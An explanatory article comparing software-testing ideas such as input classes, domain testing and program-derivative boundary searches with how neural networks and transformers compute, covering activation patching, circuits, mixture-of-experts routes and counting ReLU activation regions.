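# Locating the input boundaries where a neural network changes its internal mechanism

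## Code paths, input classes and what a neural network has instead

A mechanism boundary is a place in a neural network's input space where the network changes how it computes its answer, whether or not the answer changes. The idea comes from software testing. Nobody can run a program on every input, so testers sort the inputs into groups that the program should handle the same way, test a few inputs from each group, and pay most attention to the edges between groups, where they expect faults to cluster. Developers of neural networks face a worse version of this problem, because a language model accepts more prompts than anyone could list. Whether this method can help them depends on whether a network has anything that corresponds to the groups and edges.

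### A shipping fee with a hidden edge

The following function computes what a shop charges to send a parcel.

```
def shipping_fee(kg):
    if kg <= 20:
        return 5
    if kg < 50:
        return 9
    return freight_fee(kg)    # a separate subroutine, which also returns 9
```

A branch, in the tester's sense, is a transfer of control from one piece of code to another, such as the outcome of an `if`. The sequence of branches that a program takes on a given input is its code path. This function has three, and each belongs to its own range of parcels:

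| Parcel | Code path | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| up to 20 kg | first condition true | 5 |
| above 20 kg, below 50 kg | first condition false, second true | 9 |
| 50 kg and above | both conditions false, then `freight_fee` | 9 |

Each range is an input class, a set of inputs that a tester treats as equivalent, so that testing a few represents testing them all. Here the classes come from the code. Lee White, Edward Cohen and Steven Zeil describe how to construct them in a paper that Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann (1983) reprint in *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology*. Every decision along a path adds a condition on the input. The path condition joins these conditions with "and", and the inputs that satisfy it form one class. For the middle path, the condition is "above 20 and below 50".

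The fee jumps from 5 to 9 between 20 kg and 20.1 kg. This is a behaviour boundary, a place in input space where a small change of input produces a large change of output. *Automated black-box boundary value detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto, 2023) searches for such places without reading the code, by looking for pairs of inputs that are close together but have outputs that are far apart. Its method would find the edge at 20 kg but miss the one at 50 kg, where the fee is 9 on both sides and only the code that produces it differs. The edge at 50 kg is therefore a mechanism boundary but not a behaviour boundary, while the edge at 20 kg is both. A behaviour boundary can also occur without a mechanism boundary. The one-line function `return kg // 10`, which divides by ten and drops the remainder, has only one path, but its output jumps at every multiple of ten.

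The hidden edge matters when the code beyond it has a bug. Suppose `freight_fee` crashes on parcels above 1,000 kg. A tester who works from the shop's price list sees two fees, so they test a 10 kg parcel and a 30 kg parcel. Both tests return the right fee without running any of the subroutine, so they miss the bug.

### What testers assume about a class

Testers use the term equivalence partitioning for choosing inputs by class. The *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies testers, bases the technique on an expectation that the program will process all members of a class in the same way. If one member exposes a defect, any other member should expose it too, so one test per class is enough. The syllabus categorizes this as black-box testing, where the tester works from the specification without looking at the code. But the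 expectation concerns what happens inside the program, and it is false for parcels of 30 kg and 60 kg, which a reader of the price list would put in one class.

Even inputs that follow the same code path can behave differently. For example, a line that divides by `kg - 30` fails at exactly 30 kg and nowhere else on its path. Dobslaw and colleagues therefore call the existence of classes whose inputs all behave alike a "fundamental, simplifying assumption". The assumption is likely to hold for most code, and testers use it on that basis.

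Testers check the edges because programmers make mistakes there. The university course notes *Boundary-Value Analysis* say that collected records of defects support this, and trace the mistakes to the `if` statements and `while` loops that create the edges. A programmer who types `<` where the design calls for `<=` shifts an edge. In the shipping function, that slip would charge 9 for a parcel of exactly 20 kg. Tests at 10 kg and 35 kg would miss the error, but a test at 20 kg would catch it. Research on whether edge tests beat random ones is mixed. Dobslaw and colleagues report that an early study found random testing at least as effective, while later studies found clear benefits from testing at boundaries.

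All of this works only for edges that show in the output. If the programmer types 40 where the design specifies 50, a 45 kg parcel goes to `freight_fee`, but the customer still pays 9 and the test passes. The paper in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' report calls this coincidental correctness, meaning that an input takes the wrong path but yields the right output, and holds that no method of choosing tests by path can avoid it. Testers rely on an oracle, a person or procedure that decides whether an output is correct but doesn't check how the program produced it. White, Cohen and Zeil therefore had to assume that neighbouring paths compute different functions. This assumption greatly simplifies their method, but it excludes the edge at 50 kg, where both paths give the same fee.

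With neural networks, even defining the input classes is difficult. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) says one reason ideas of coverage don't carry over from code is that adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to provoke an error, break the assumption that members of a class behave alike. In a self-driving example from *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the network correctly steers left on a photograph of a road but steers right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy that any tester would have put in the same class.

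### The same operations on every input

A neural network is a function made of many small arithmetic units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a connection weight, adds up the products and a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total *u*. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns *u* if *u* is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron that returns 0 is off and has no influence on the next layer. The connection weights and biases are set by training, not by a programmer. Computing the layers in order, from input to output, is called a forward pass.

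Two neurons are enough to compute the shop's fee for parcels that weigh a whole number of kilograms:

fee = 5 + 4 × ReLU(kg − 20) − 4 × ReLU(kg − 21)

At 10 kg both neurons are off and the fee is 5. At 30 kg they output 10 and 9, so the fee is 5 + 40 − 36 = 9. At 60 kg they output 40 and 39, and the fee is again 9. Every parcel goes through the same two subtractions and two multiplications, so a tester would find the same code path for all of them.

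Pei and colleagues observed the same thing at full scale. They write that neural networks "do not have explicit branches", and for most of the systems they tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code while fewer than 10% of the neurons responded above a threshold. Complete code coverage therefore shows almost nothing about how thoroughly a network has been tested. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, say this is because a network's control flow is simple and what it has learned is in its parameters.

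That leaves open whether a network can reach one result in several ways. A small network from Sun and colleagues' running example suggests that it can. It takes two numbers and passes them through two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of three neurons each, with all biases at zero. On the input (0, 1) the first hidden layer returns 1, 0 and 1; on (0, −1) it returns 0, 2 and 0. The neurons that are on in one case are off in the other. The third neuron of the next layer has connection weights −1, 4 and 9, so it computes −1 + 9 = 8 in the first case and 4 × 2 = 8 in the second. An observer who sees only the 8 cannot tell the two cases apart, just as nobody can tell from a fee of 9 whether `freight_fee` ran. The arithmetic alone isn't enough to decide whether these are two ways of getting to 8 or two instances of one way. One method of dividing a network's inputs into regions treats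 them as separate paths, because it counts each ReLU as an `if`.

### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the design behind today's language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has one running vector, the residual stream, which every part of the model reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write them, apart from a rescaling step, as

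*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

where *h* stands for the residual stream as the layer finds it and *h*″ for what it hands on.

The term Attn is the sum of several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes a "query" vector, a "key" vector and a "value" vector from each position. The better a position's key matches a query, the larger the share of its value that the head copies to the query's position. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is a block of neurons like those above. It applies the same computation to each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

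Any two prompts of the same length trigger the same matrix multiplications in the same order. The program around the model has a few real branches, such as the check on whether to stop writing, but they don't affect how the model computes a token. The model's processing of a tax law question differs from its processing of a request for a poem only in the values computed, which determine which neurons respond and how much each attention head copies from each position. In many recent models, the neurons also have no sharp boundary between on and off. Barez and colleagues mention that Llama 3, for example, replaces ReLU with a gated activation function called SwiGLU, whose response changes smoothly around zero.

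Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) contrasts them with dense models, which apply the same parameters to every input. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with several networks, called experts. A router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, and the layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores. This selection is a discrete choice that a tester could log. The design is not rare. When Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) checked one public ranking in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, the ten best models with a known architecture were all mixture-of-experts models.

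They also found that the logged routes are related to a token's meaning in context. They followed 500 occurrences of the colon through the 48 layers of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording the top-scoring expert at each layer. Although the token is the same, colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something and colons in clock times took visibly different routes. In another model, tokens that shared an identical route through the middle layers tended to share a meaning, even across English, Chinese and Spanish.

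A token's route through the experts comes closer to a code path than anything in a dense model, but it still falls short in some ways. Attention has no router, and the arithmetic inside an expert is as free of branches as in a dense model. Single experts are also hard to interpret. *RouterInterp* (2026), which generates verbal descriptions of when a model uses each expert, reports that no single concept captures an expert's behaviour, so a route identifies the experts involved without explaining what they did. There are also too many conceivable routes to test one input for each. With 128 experts in each of 48 layers, a token has 128⁴⁸ (about 10¹⁰¹) conceivable routes, counting only the top expert in each layer.

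### Finding out which parts matter

A neural network's code listing shows no branches, so researchers look for its mechanism by intervening on the network. A mechanism here is the causal structure by which a network gets from input to output, described at a stated level of detail. The level matters because the same computation can look uniform when described by whole layers and varied when described by single neurons.

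The basic intervention is patching, which means replacing an internal value with the value from another input and observing the effect on the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) describes it as three forward passes. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and then on "The capital of Italy is", storing its internal values each time. The researcher then runs the first prompt again with the output of one attention head copied from the second. If the model's preference shifts from Paris towards Rome, that head carries information about the country. If the preference does not change, the head probably does not matter here, or another part of the model has compensated for the change.

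Ablation is related to patching but cruder. It removes a component's contribution by replacing it with an uninformative value, which may be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input. If performance drops, the component was necessary. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of work, runs several checks side by side because the result depends on the type of ablation, and a different type can reverse the ranking of two methods.

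With enough such interventions, a researcher can isolate a circuit, a small part of the network's graph of components that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. The graph's nodes are typically attention heads and MLPs, and its edges show which component reads what another has written to the residual stream. A circuit seems to be the natural counterpart of a code path, and much of the case for mechanism boundaries depends on that comparison. But a code path accounts for all of a program's output, while a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues. The components outside the circuit may be the ones that handle unusual inputs, which testers worry about most. Makou and colleagues also warn that two circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation.

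The practical reason for wanting a neural-network counterpart to code paths is to support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. For ordinary software, part of the evidence can be coverage, the share of some stated set of units, regions or classes that the tests have exercised. Sun and colleagues point out that the avionics standard DO-178C requires a strict version, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Such an argument assumes, among other things, that the units are worth counting. Branches are, because each marks a point where the program starts to treat inputs differently. In a dense transformer, the first test exercises every line of code, so a developer who wants to claim that the tests have reached every kind of processing has to define a kind of processing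 that can play the role of a path.

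## How software testers find a boundary

A tester who can read a program's code finds the boundary between two input classes from its conditions. Without the code, the tester has to run the program and compare its outputs on inputs that lie close together, and a search algorithm can do most of that work.

### Reading the edges from the code

In 1980, Lee White and Edward Cohen published domain testing, a method for code that testers can read. A domain is the set of inputs that follow one path through the code. Each condition on the path sets one border of the domain, and the method checks whether that border is in the right place.

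If it isn't, some inputs follow the wrong path. White, Cohen and Zeil, in the paper that Chandrasekaran and colleagues reprint, call this a domain error, as opposed to a computation error, in which the input follows the right path but the code there applies the wrong formula. In the shipping function, typing `kg <= 25` instead of `kg <= 20` is a domain error, and typing `return 8` instead of `return 9` a computation error. According to *Boundary-Value Analysis*, tests at the border can detect both kinds, while tests in the interior of a class detect only computation errors.

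*Software Quality Engineering* (Tian, 2007) lists five ways a border can be wrong. It can be shifted. It can have the wrong closure, which puts the border value itself on the wrong side, as when `<` replaces `<=`. If it depends on two quantities, it can be tilted because the code weights one of them wrongly. It can also be missing, or be an extra border that the design doesn't call for. The edge at 50 kg is an extra border because the shop's price list doesn't include it.

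The tester checks a border with on points and off points. An on point lies on the border, and an off point lies a small distance ε away, on the side that does not include the border value. For the border at 20 kg, and scales that read to a tenth of a kilogram, the on point is 20 and the off point is 20.1. The program charges 5 for the on point and 9 for the off point. The tester would see a wrong fee if the correct border were at 25 kg, because 20.1 kg should then cost 5, or at 15 kg, because 20 kg should then cost 9. When both fees are right, the border is at most a tenth of a kilogram out of place.

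When a border depends on two quantities, one on point is not enough. Suppose the code grants a cheap rate if

weight in kg + length in dm ≤ 30

but the correct rule is

2 × weight in kg + length in dm ≤ 45.

These two borders cross at 15 kg and 15 dm. An on point there gets the cheap rate under both rules, and an off point at 15 kg and 15.1 dm gets the higher rate under both, so both tests pass even though the code's border is tilted. An on point at 25 kg and 5 dm exposes the error, because it gets the cheap rate under the code's rule but the higher rate under the correct one. White, Cohen and Zeil therefore use two on points with an off point between them. If all three outputs are right, the correct border must pass between the off point and each on point. A smaller ε leaves less room for an error in the border.

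The same argument works for any number of input quantities. A linear border in *N* quantities needs *N* on points and one off point, so a domain with *P* such borders needs at most (*N* + 1) × *P* tests. With ten quantities and five borders, that is at most 55 tests. Conditions that require exact equality or inequality raise the bound to (*N* + 3) × *P*, which still grows linearly.

These small numbers depend on assumptions. White, Cohen and Zeil rule out coincidental correctness and require neighbouring paths to compute different functions. They also assume that each border comes from a single condition with no "and" or "or", that the border in the code and the correct border are both linear, and that inputs vary continuously. Continuity matters little unless a domain is about as small as the gap between neighbouring input values. Curved borders are a bigger problem, because they can require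 too many test points.

They also assume that the code has no missing borders. Suppose `freight_fee` crashes on parcels over 1,000 kg because the programmer forgot to check for them. The code then has no condition at 1,000 kg, so testers cannot derive an on point from it. No method that derives its tests from the paths in the code can systematically find such an omission.

Even when every assumption holds, a program can have too many paths to test. Thirty independent `if` statements in a row give 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, and a loop can make the number infinite. White and Zeil proved that, in programs that meet the assumptions, a tester needs at most *m* + *n* + 1 paths through a condition to check it, where *m* is the number of input variables and *n* the number of other variables in the program. However, they had no efficient way to pick the smallest sufficient set in advance. Their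 criterion only shows whether another path could reveal anything new after a tester has tried some.

To place on and off points, a tester needs each condition in terms of the input, but code often tests a variable that it has computed along the way. Symbolic execution expresses these conditions in terms of the input by running the program on symbols instead of numbers. In an example from White, Cohen and Zeil, a program reads *A* and *B*, sets *C* to *B* + 1 if *A* is above 5 and to *B* − 1 otherwise, and later tests whether *C* ≤ 0. That condition means *B* ≤ −1 on the first path and *B* ≤ 1 on the second, so one line of code creates two different borders. If all the conditions along a path are linear in the input, linear programming can determine whether any input satisfies them together. No algorithm can determine this for every program.

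Later tools automated this work. Dobslaw and colleagues describe a tool by Pandita and others that adds conditions on either side of each existing condition, then uses symbolic execution to find inputs that reach the new conditions. It raised the share of borders with tests on both sides by 23% on average, and the number of faults the tests detected by 11%.

Domain testing can locate the edge at 50 kg because the condition is in the code, but it can't check whether the edge is in the right place, because the fee is the same on both sides.

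### Comparing outputs when there is no specification

Often a tester cannot read the code, and the specification is vague or doesn't exist. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, proposed a definition of a boundary that needs neither. They adapted the derivative from calculus, which measures how fast a function's value changes as its input changes. Programs may take and return text, dates or lists, which nobody can subtract, so they replaced the two subtractions with two distance functions:

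PD(*a*, *b*) = *d*ₒᵤₜ(*P*(*a*), *P*(*b*)) / *d*ᵢₙ(*a*, *b*)

Here *P*(*a*) is the program's output on input *a*, *d*ₒᵤₜ is the distance between two outputs, and *d*ᵢₙ is the distance between two inputs. A high ratio points to a behaviour boundary between the two inputs. Feldt and Dobslaw call the ratio a program derivative only when *b* is the nearest neighbour of *a*, and a difference quotient in the general case. Later work calls both program derivatives.

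For the shipping function, the obvious distances are the difference in kilograms and the difference in fee. The last column of the table uses another output distance, which is 1 if the two inputs follow different code paths and 0 otherwise.

| Pair of parcels | Fees | Derivative from fees | Derivative from code paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg, 11 kg | 5, 5 | 0 / 1 = 0 | 0 / 1 = 0 |
| 20 kg, 21 kg | 5, 9 | 4 / 1 = 4 | 1 / 1 = 1 |
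| 49 kg, 50 kg | 9, 9 | 0 / 1 = 0 | 1 / 1 = 1 |

The derivative misses the edge at 50 when it is computed from fees, but finds the edges at both 20 and 50 when it is computed from code paths. Feldt and Dobslaw suggest extensions of this kind, since testers can also measure distances between program states and between execution traces (records of what the program did as it ran). The formula can therefore handle a mechanism boundary, as long as someone supplies a distance between two ways of computing an answer.

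Feldt and Dobslaw recommend a distance based on compression as the default for inputs and outputs of any type. A computer prints both objects as text and compresses them, first separately and then together. If the joint file is hardly longer than the file for one object alone, the two share most of their content and are close. Feldt and Dobslaw tried this on two versions, one of them faulty, of a program that should add two numbers and reject negative inputs and any value of 6 or more. A heat map of the derivative over a grid of inputs showed the edges of the accepted region. In the faulty version, anyone could see that this region was too large without reading the code.

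Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020) introduced the term "boundary value exploration" in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* for techniques that propose candidate boundaries for a tester to examine. They distinguish expected boundaries, which follow from the specification or the tester's understanding of it, from actual boundaries, which exist in the implementation. Exploration finds actual boundaries, and a person then judges whether they should be there.

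The test case was the Julia programming language's date library. The library gives its latest possible date as 31 December of the year 252,522,163,911,149, but it accepted the following day. A tester working only from the documented maximum would therefore have put the boundary in the wrong place. Raising the year past the limit while keeping the day at 31 produced an invalid date whose day was 28, without an error message. An out-of-range month or day did trigger an error.

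### Automating the search

Computing the derivative for every pair of inputs is impossible for most programs, so a search has to choose which pairs to try. This is harder than ordinary optimization because the derivative may be zero everywhere within a class, in which case it doesn't indicate the direction of the boundary.

AutoBVA, the tool that Dobslaw and colleagues built in 2023, starts by drawing a random input. The sampling method turned out to matter a great deal, because almost all 64-bit numbers are enormous and uniform sampling rarely tries the small ones, where many boundaries lie. AutoBVA instead randomly chooses how many leading zeros the number has in binary, so it tries small numbers much more often.

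From the starting point, it generates pairs in one of two ways. Local neighbour sampling adds or subtracts 1 from each argument and pairs the result with the starting point. Boundary crossing search picks one argument and one direction, takes steps that double in size until the output changes, and then repeatedly halves the interval to locate the change. On the shipping function, with the difference in fee as the output distance, a search that moves down from 60 kg would try 59, 57, 53, 45, 29 and −3. The fee first changes at −3, and halving the interval between 29 and −3 leads to the pair (20, 21). The search would miss the edge at 50, but it would show the tester that the function charges 5 for a parcel of negative weight.

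A filter then discards pairs whose derivative is below a threshold, and an archive stores the rest without duplicates. Since the archive can hold thousands of similar pairs, the tool sorts them into three groups: those with two valid outputs, one valid output and one error, or two errors. It clusters each group by how the outputs differ and shows the tester one example per cluster.

The pairs with one valid output and one error mark the boundary between valid and invalid inputs, which researchers had searched for before. Such a search can start from inputs that the program accepts and move away from them in small steps until the program rejects them. This yields matched inputs just inside and just outside the boundary. The distance between outputs is easy to define here, since the program either accepts an input or doesn't. But as Dobslaw and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper, this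 search ignores the boundaries between valid inputs.

Dobslaw and colleagues ran AutoBVA 20 times on each of four functions, for 30 seconds and for ten minutes. The number of candidates was a poor indicator of their variety. On the date function, ten-minute runs of local neighbour sampling found an average of 4,352 candidates, which covered only 5 of the 11 clusters. Boundary crossing search found 897 candidates and covered 7.5 clusters on average. Across all its runs, it found six clusters that the simpler method never did.

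A tester would be unlikely to think of some of the edges. A function that sorts people by body mass index changed its output from "underweight" to "severely obese" when the weight of a person 1 cm tall rose from 0 to 1 kg. Another function, which turns a number of bytes into readable text such as "2.1 kB", crashed at about 10²¹ bytes because it ran out of units.

The team then ran the tool for 30 seconds on each of 613 functions from Julia's core library and found candidates in just over 70% of them. One involved `max`, which returns the larger of two numbers. It raised an error when given −1 and a zero stored as an unsigned 64-bit integer (a format without negative numbers), but correctly returned 0 when the zero was in the 8-, 16- or 32-bit format. Julia's developers replied that they didn't consider this behaviour unexpected, but they accepted a correction to the documentation.

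These results show that a search can find useful edges without a specification, but they don't show what share of the edges it finds. Dobslaw and colleagues had no complete list of boundaries to compare against, and they tested only functions with up to three integer arguments. They also used a crude output distance, the difference in length between the two outputs when printed. It was fast enough to allow a broad search, but it affected which edges the tool found. In the byte function, the tool flagged the step from "9B" to "10B", where only the number of digits changes. It also flagged the point where the position given in an error message changed from 9 to 10, but missed the equivalent changes from 7 to 8 and from 8 to 9. On the shipping function it would miss even the edge at 20 kg, because the outputs on either side, "5" and "9", are equally long.

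### Newer searches

A search that only looks for high derivatives tends to return the same few extreme boundaries. *SETBVE* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues, 2025) divides a program's possible behaviours into a grid of cells, so that its archive holds candidates from many kinds of behaviour. One module samples inputs, another explores from existing candidates, and a third follows a known boundary to find more of it. The older method typically stopped improving after 30 seconds, while SETBVE was still finding better and more varied candidates in ten-minute runs. Akbarova and colleagues conclude that searching for variety as well as high derivatives reveals more edge cases than searching for high derivatives alone.

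The method also required someone to write the search steps by hand for each type of input, which in practice limited it mostly to numbers. *Automated Exploration and Explanation of Software Boundaries* (Akbarova, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes its own search strategies, extending the method to functions with non-numeric inputs. The thesis also reports a study in which software professionals found a language model's explanations of boundaries useful, but their trust in them was fragile. The work covers only single functions and does not measure how many faults the boundaries reveal.

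The tools above assume that a program always returns the same output for the same input. *Where Does Balance Break?* (2026) presents BBExplorer, a tool that doesn't need this assumption. It searches for the settings at which a computer game stops being balanced, and simulated matches with the same settings can end differently. BBExplorer divides a fixed budget of simulations equally among several starting points. From each one, it tries steps up and down in each setting. It screens these candidates first, then runs the full number of repeated simulations only on those that seem closest to the boundary. If the best candidate isn't close enough, the tool moves to that candidate and continues with a smaller step. Language models often pick their words partly at random, so a search on their outputs would involve the same trade-off between trying more inputs and repeating the same one.

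### What the methods need and what a network supplies

The methods differ in what they demand of the program, and a neural network meets only some of these demands.

| Requirement | Methods that need it | What a neural network supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Readable conditions | Domain testing, symbolic execution | ReLU neurons and expert routers contain conditions that a computer can write out, but no programmer chose them and there are very many. Smooth activation functions contain none. |
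| An ordered input | On and off points, searches that halve an interval | Available for sensor readings or the brightness of an image. There is no "next" prompt after a given one. |
| A distance on inputs | Program derivative and the searches based on it | Easy to define for numbers. For text, a count of changed words is possible but only loosely related to meaning. |
| A distance on outputs | Program derivative and the searches based on it | Available, since a classifier or language model gives a numerical score to each possible answer. |

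The distance between inputs is a problem for text because the size of an edit doesn't reliably show how much the right answer changes. Adding "not" to a prompt can reverse the right answer, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and leave the answer the same. A large derivative between two prompts may therefore only show that the model has responded correctly to a difference in meaning.

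A search that measures the distance between outputs can find a network's behaviour boundaries, but it would miss any edge like the one at 50 kg. In ordinary code, a tester can find that edge by comparing logs of the branches taken. In a dense network, the tester has to compare internal values instead. Dobslaw and colleagues (2020) mention one such approach, by Kim and others, which chooses test inputs using distances between activation traces, the recorded responses of a network's neurons. But neurons respond a little differently to almost any two inputs, so someone has to decide which differences amount to a different way of computing the answer before a search can use them.

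## Two ways to divide a network's inputs into regions

Researchers have tried two rules for deciding which internal differences place inputs in separate regions. The strict rule treats every ReLU as an `if` statement and puts two inputs in the same region only if they activate exactly the same neurons. The loose rule groups internal states that lead to nearly the same output, even if individual neurons differ, so a border lies wherever a small change to the state changes the output abruptly.

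### Activation regions

The following network has one input, *x*, and two neurons:

*y* = ReLU(*x* − 1) + 2 × ReLU(3 − *x*)

The first neuron is on when *x* is above 1, and the second is on when *x* is below 3. If we know which neurons are on, we can drop the others and remove the ReLUs from the rest. This leaves an affine formula, which is a fixed multiple of the input plus a constant.

| Input | Neurons on | Formula | Slope |
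|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | second only | 2(3 − *x*) = 6 − 2*x* | −2 |
| between 1 and 3 | both | (*x* − 1) + 2(3 − *x*) = 5 − *x* | −1 |
| above 3 | first only | *x* − 1 | 1 |

An activation region is the set of inputs for which the same neurons are on. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) records each region's pattern as a string of digits, with 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off. The three regions above have the patterns 01, 11 and 10. The pattern 00 never occurs, because no number is both below 1 and above 3.

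*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) calls such a string a spline code and notes that it also labels a pathway through the layers. It therefore corresponds exactly to a code path. Each neuron contributes an inequality, and together the inequalities form the path condition.

Larger ReLU networks work the same way. If the first two layers have connection weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ and biases *b*₁ and *b*₂, the totals in the second layer are

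*W*₂*D*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

where *D* is a matrix that multiplies each first-layer neuron by 1 if it is on and by 0 if it is off. *D* is the same for every input in a region, so the whole expression is one affine formula there. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, prove that this holds for many common designs, including convolutional and residual networks, as long as the activation functions consist of straight pieces. They also define a distance between two images that compares the regions the images fall into, which a program derivative could use in place of a distance between outputs.

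The network's output is continuous at these edges, since the formulas on both sides give 4 at *x* = 1 and 2 at *x* = 3. Only its slope changes, whereas the shipping fee in the code example jumps from 5 to 9. A program derivative computed from outputs can therefore miss such an edge. For example, the output falls from 2.1 at *x* = 2.9 to 2 at *x* = 3, then rises back to 2.1 at *x* = 3.1, so the derivative for the pair 2.9 and 3.1 is 0.

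A behaviour boundary can also lie inside a region. Suppose a system reports "high" whenever *y* is above 5. Its answer changes at *x* = 6, where no neuron switches.

Some edges mark no change in the output's formula. For example, adding ReLU(*x* − 2) − ReLU(*x* − 2) gives the network two more neurons that always cancel out, so the pattern now changes at 2 but the formula for *y* doesn't. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) avoids such edges, including the one at 2, by counting linear regions, the largest connected areas in which the output follows a single formula.

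### How many regions there are

When a network has two inputs, each neuron in its first layer switches along a straight line, and the lines cut the plane into regions. The first line makes two regions out of one. The *k*-th line crosses the *k* − 1 earlier ones, which cut it into *k* pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Twenty neurons therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions. For *n* neurons and *d* inputs, the maximum is

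C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items out of *n*. A layer reaches this maximum if its edges are in general position, which in the plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum is 2ⁿ and every pattern can occur.

Further layers multiply the count because a layer can fold its input space. The function |*x*|, which two neurons can compute as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), sends 2 and −2 to the same value. If a neuron in the next layer switches at |*x*| = 1, it switches at two places in the input, 1 and −1. It works like cutting a folded sheet of paper, where one cut leaves a hole in every layer of the sheet. By folding in every layer but the last, Montúfar and colleagues construct networks with at least

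⌊*n*₁/*d*⌋ᵈ × … × ⌊*n*ₗ₋₁/*d*⌋ᵈ × [C(*n*ₗ, 0) + … + C(*n*ₗ, *d*)]

linear regions, where *n*₁ to *n*ₗ are the numbers of neurons in the *l* layers and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, that is 5² × 56 = 1,400, compared with 211 for the same twenty neurons in one layer. A third layer of ten raises it to 35,000.

These numbers are what well-chosen weights can achieve, and training may produce different ones. Drammis and colleagues trained networks with 24 neurons in one, two or three layers to recognize images of handwritten characters. The deeper networks were less accurate, and accuracy rose with the number of regions. Folding could add little here, since a single layer of 24 neurons with 784 pixels as inputs can already produce all 2²⁴ patterns.

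Folding also makes it harder to interpret a region as a way of computing. When early layers map several areas of input space onto the same values, the later layers apply the same computation to all of them. Montúfar and colleagues see this reuse as the main advantage of depth. A count of activation regions includes each of these areas separately, even though the network processes them identically after the fold.

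### Listing every region

For a small network, a computer can list every region exactly. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, do it as follows:

1. Start with the whole input space as one region.
2. Take the next neuron in the layer and check whether its edge passes through the region. The region is a list of linear inequalities, so linear programming can answer this.
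3. If the edge passes through, split the region and continue with both parts. Otherwise keep the region whole and go to the next neuron.
4. After the last neuron in the layer, work out the formula that each region passes to the next layer. The next layer's edges are straight within each region, so the same steps can divide it further.

In the two-neuron network, the first neuron splits the line at 1. The second neuron's edge is at 3, so it splits only the part above 1. This gives the three regions in the table.

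Drammis and colleagues use the same procedure for the deeper layers but treat the first layer differently. Their networks have far more inputs than first-layer neurons, so nearly every first-layer pattern occurs. The program therefore puts all the possible patterns in a queue, and each of 99 parallel workers takes one at a time. The worker looks for an input that produces the pattern and, if there is one, finds all the regions that the deeper layers create within that pattern's region.

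The networks had two hidden layers of 11 to 15 neurons each and took images of up to 28 × 28 pixels. The largest had over a hundred million regions. In one network with 15 neurons per layer, each of the 2¹⁵ first-layer patterns took an average of 43 seconds to process. The total is about 16 days of computing, or four hours when split among 99 workers. Adding two neurons to each layer multiplied both the number of regions and the runtime by about ten. If that rate held, two layers of 100 neurons would have more than 10⁴² times as many regions as two layers of 15.

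Sampling inputs at random can miss many regions. Balestriero and LeCun compared it with their exact method, which lists every region, on single layers with random weights, giving both the same computing time. With two input dimensions, sampling found nearly all the regions. With eight input dimensions and 128 neurons, it found 136,748 of 386,566, or about 35%. Sampling finds large regions quickly, but the time it needs to find small ones grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. It could therefore miss a rare mechanism that the network uses only in a small region.

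### Why a transformer has no exact regions

The list is exact because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. The slope of a smooth activation function, such as GELU in GPT-2 or SwiGLU in Llama 3, changes continuously with the input, so neighbouring inputs generally don't share an affine formula. Balestriero and Baraniuk can cover smooth functions like the sigmoid only by approximating them with linear pieces.

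Attention causes a similar problem. A head computes a score *s*ᵢ for each position and converts the scores into shares with the softmax function:

shareᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₜ))

Here *t* is the number of positions the head can read. Each of these shares is above zero and varies smoothly with the scores, so the head never switches a position off. Even the scores are not affine in the input, because each is the product of a query and a key that both depend on the input.

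Theorists can still count regions in idealized models, though neither of the following results locates a region boundary in a real language model. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the number of regions in a "tropical" transformer, in which attention divides the input space into discrete cells. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) shows that the number of linear regions a transformer can have grows exponentially with depth.

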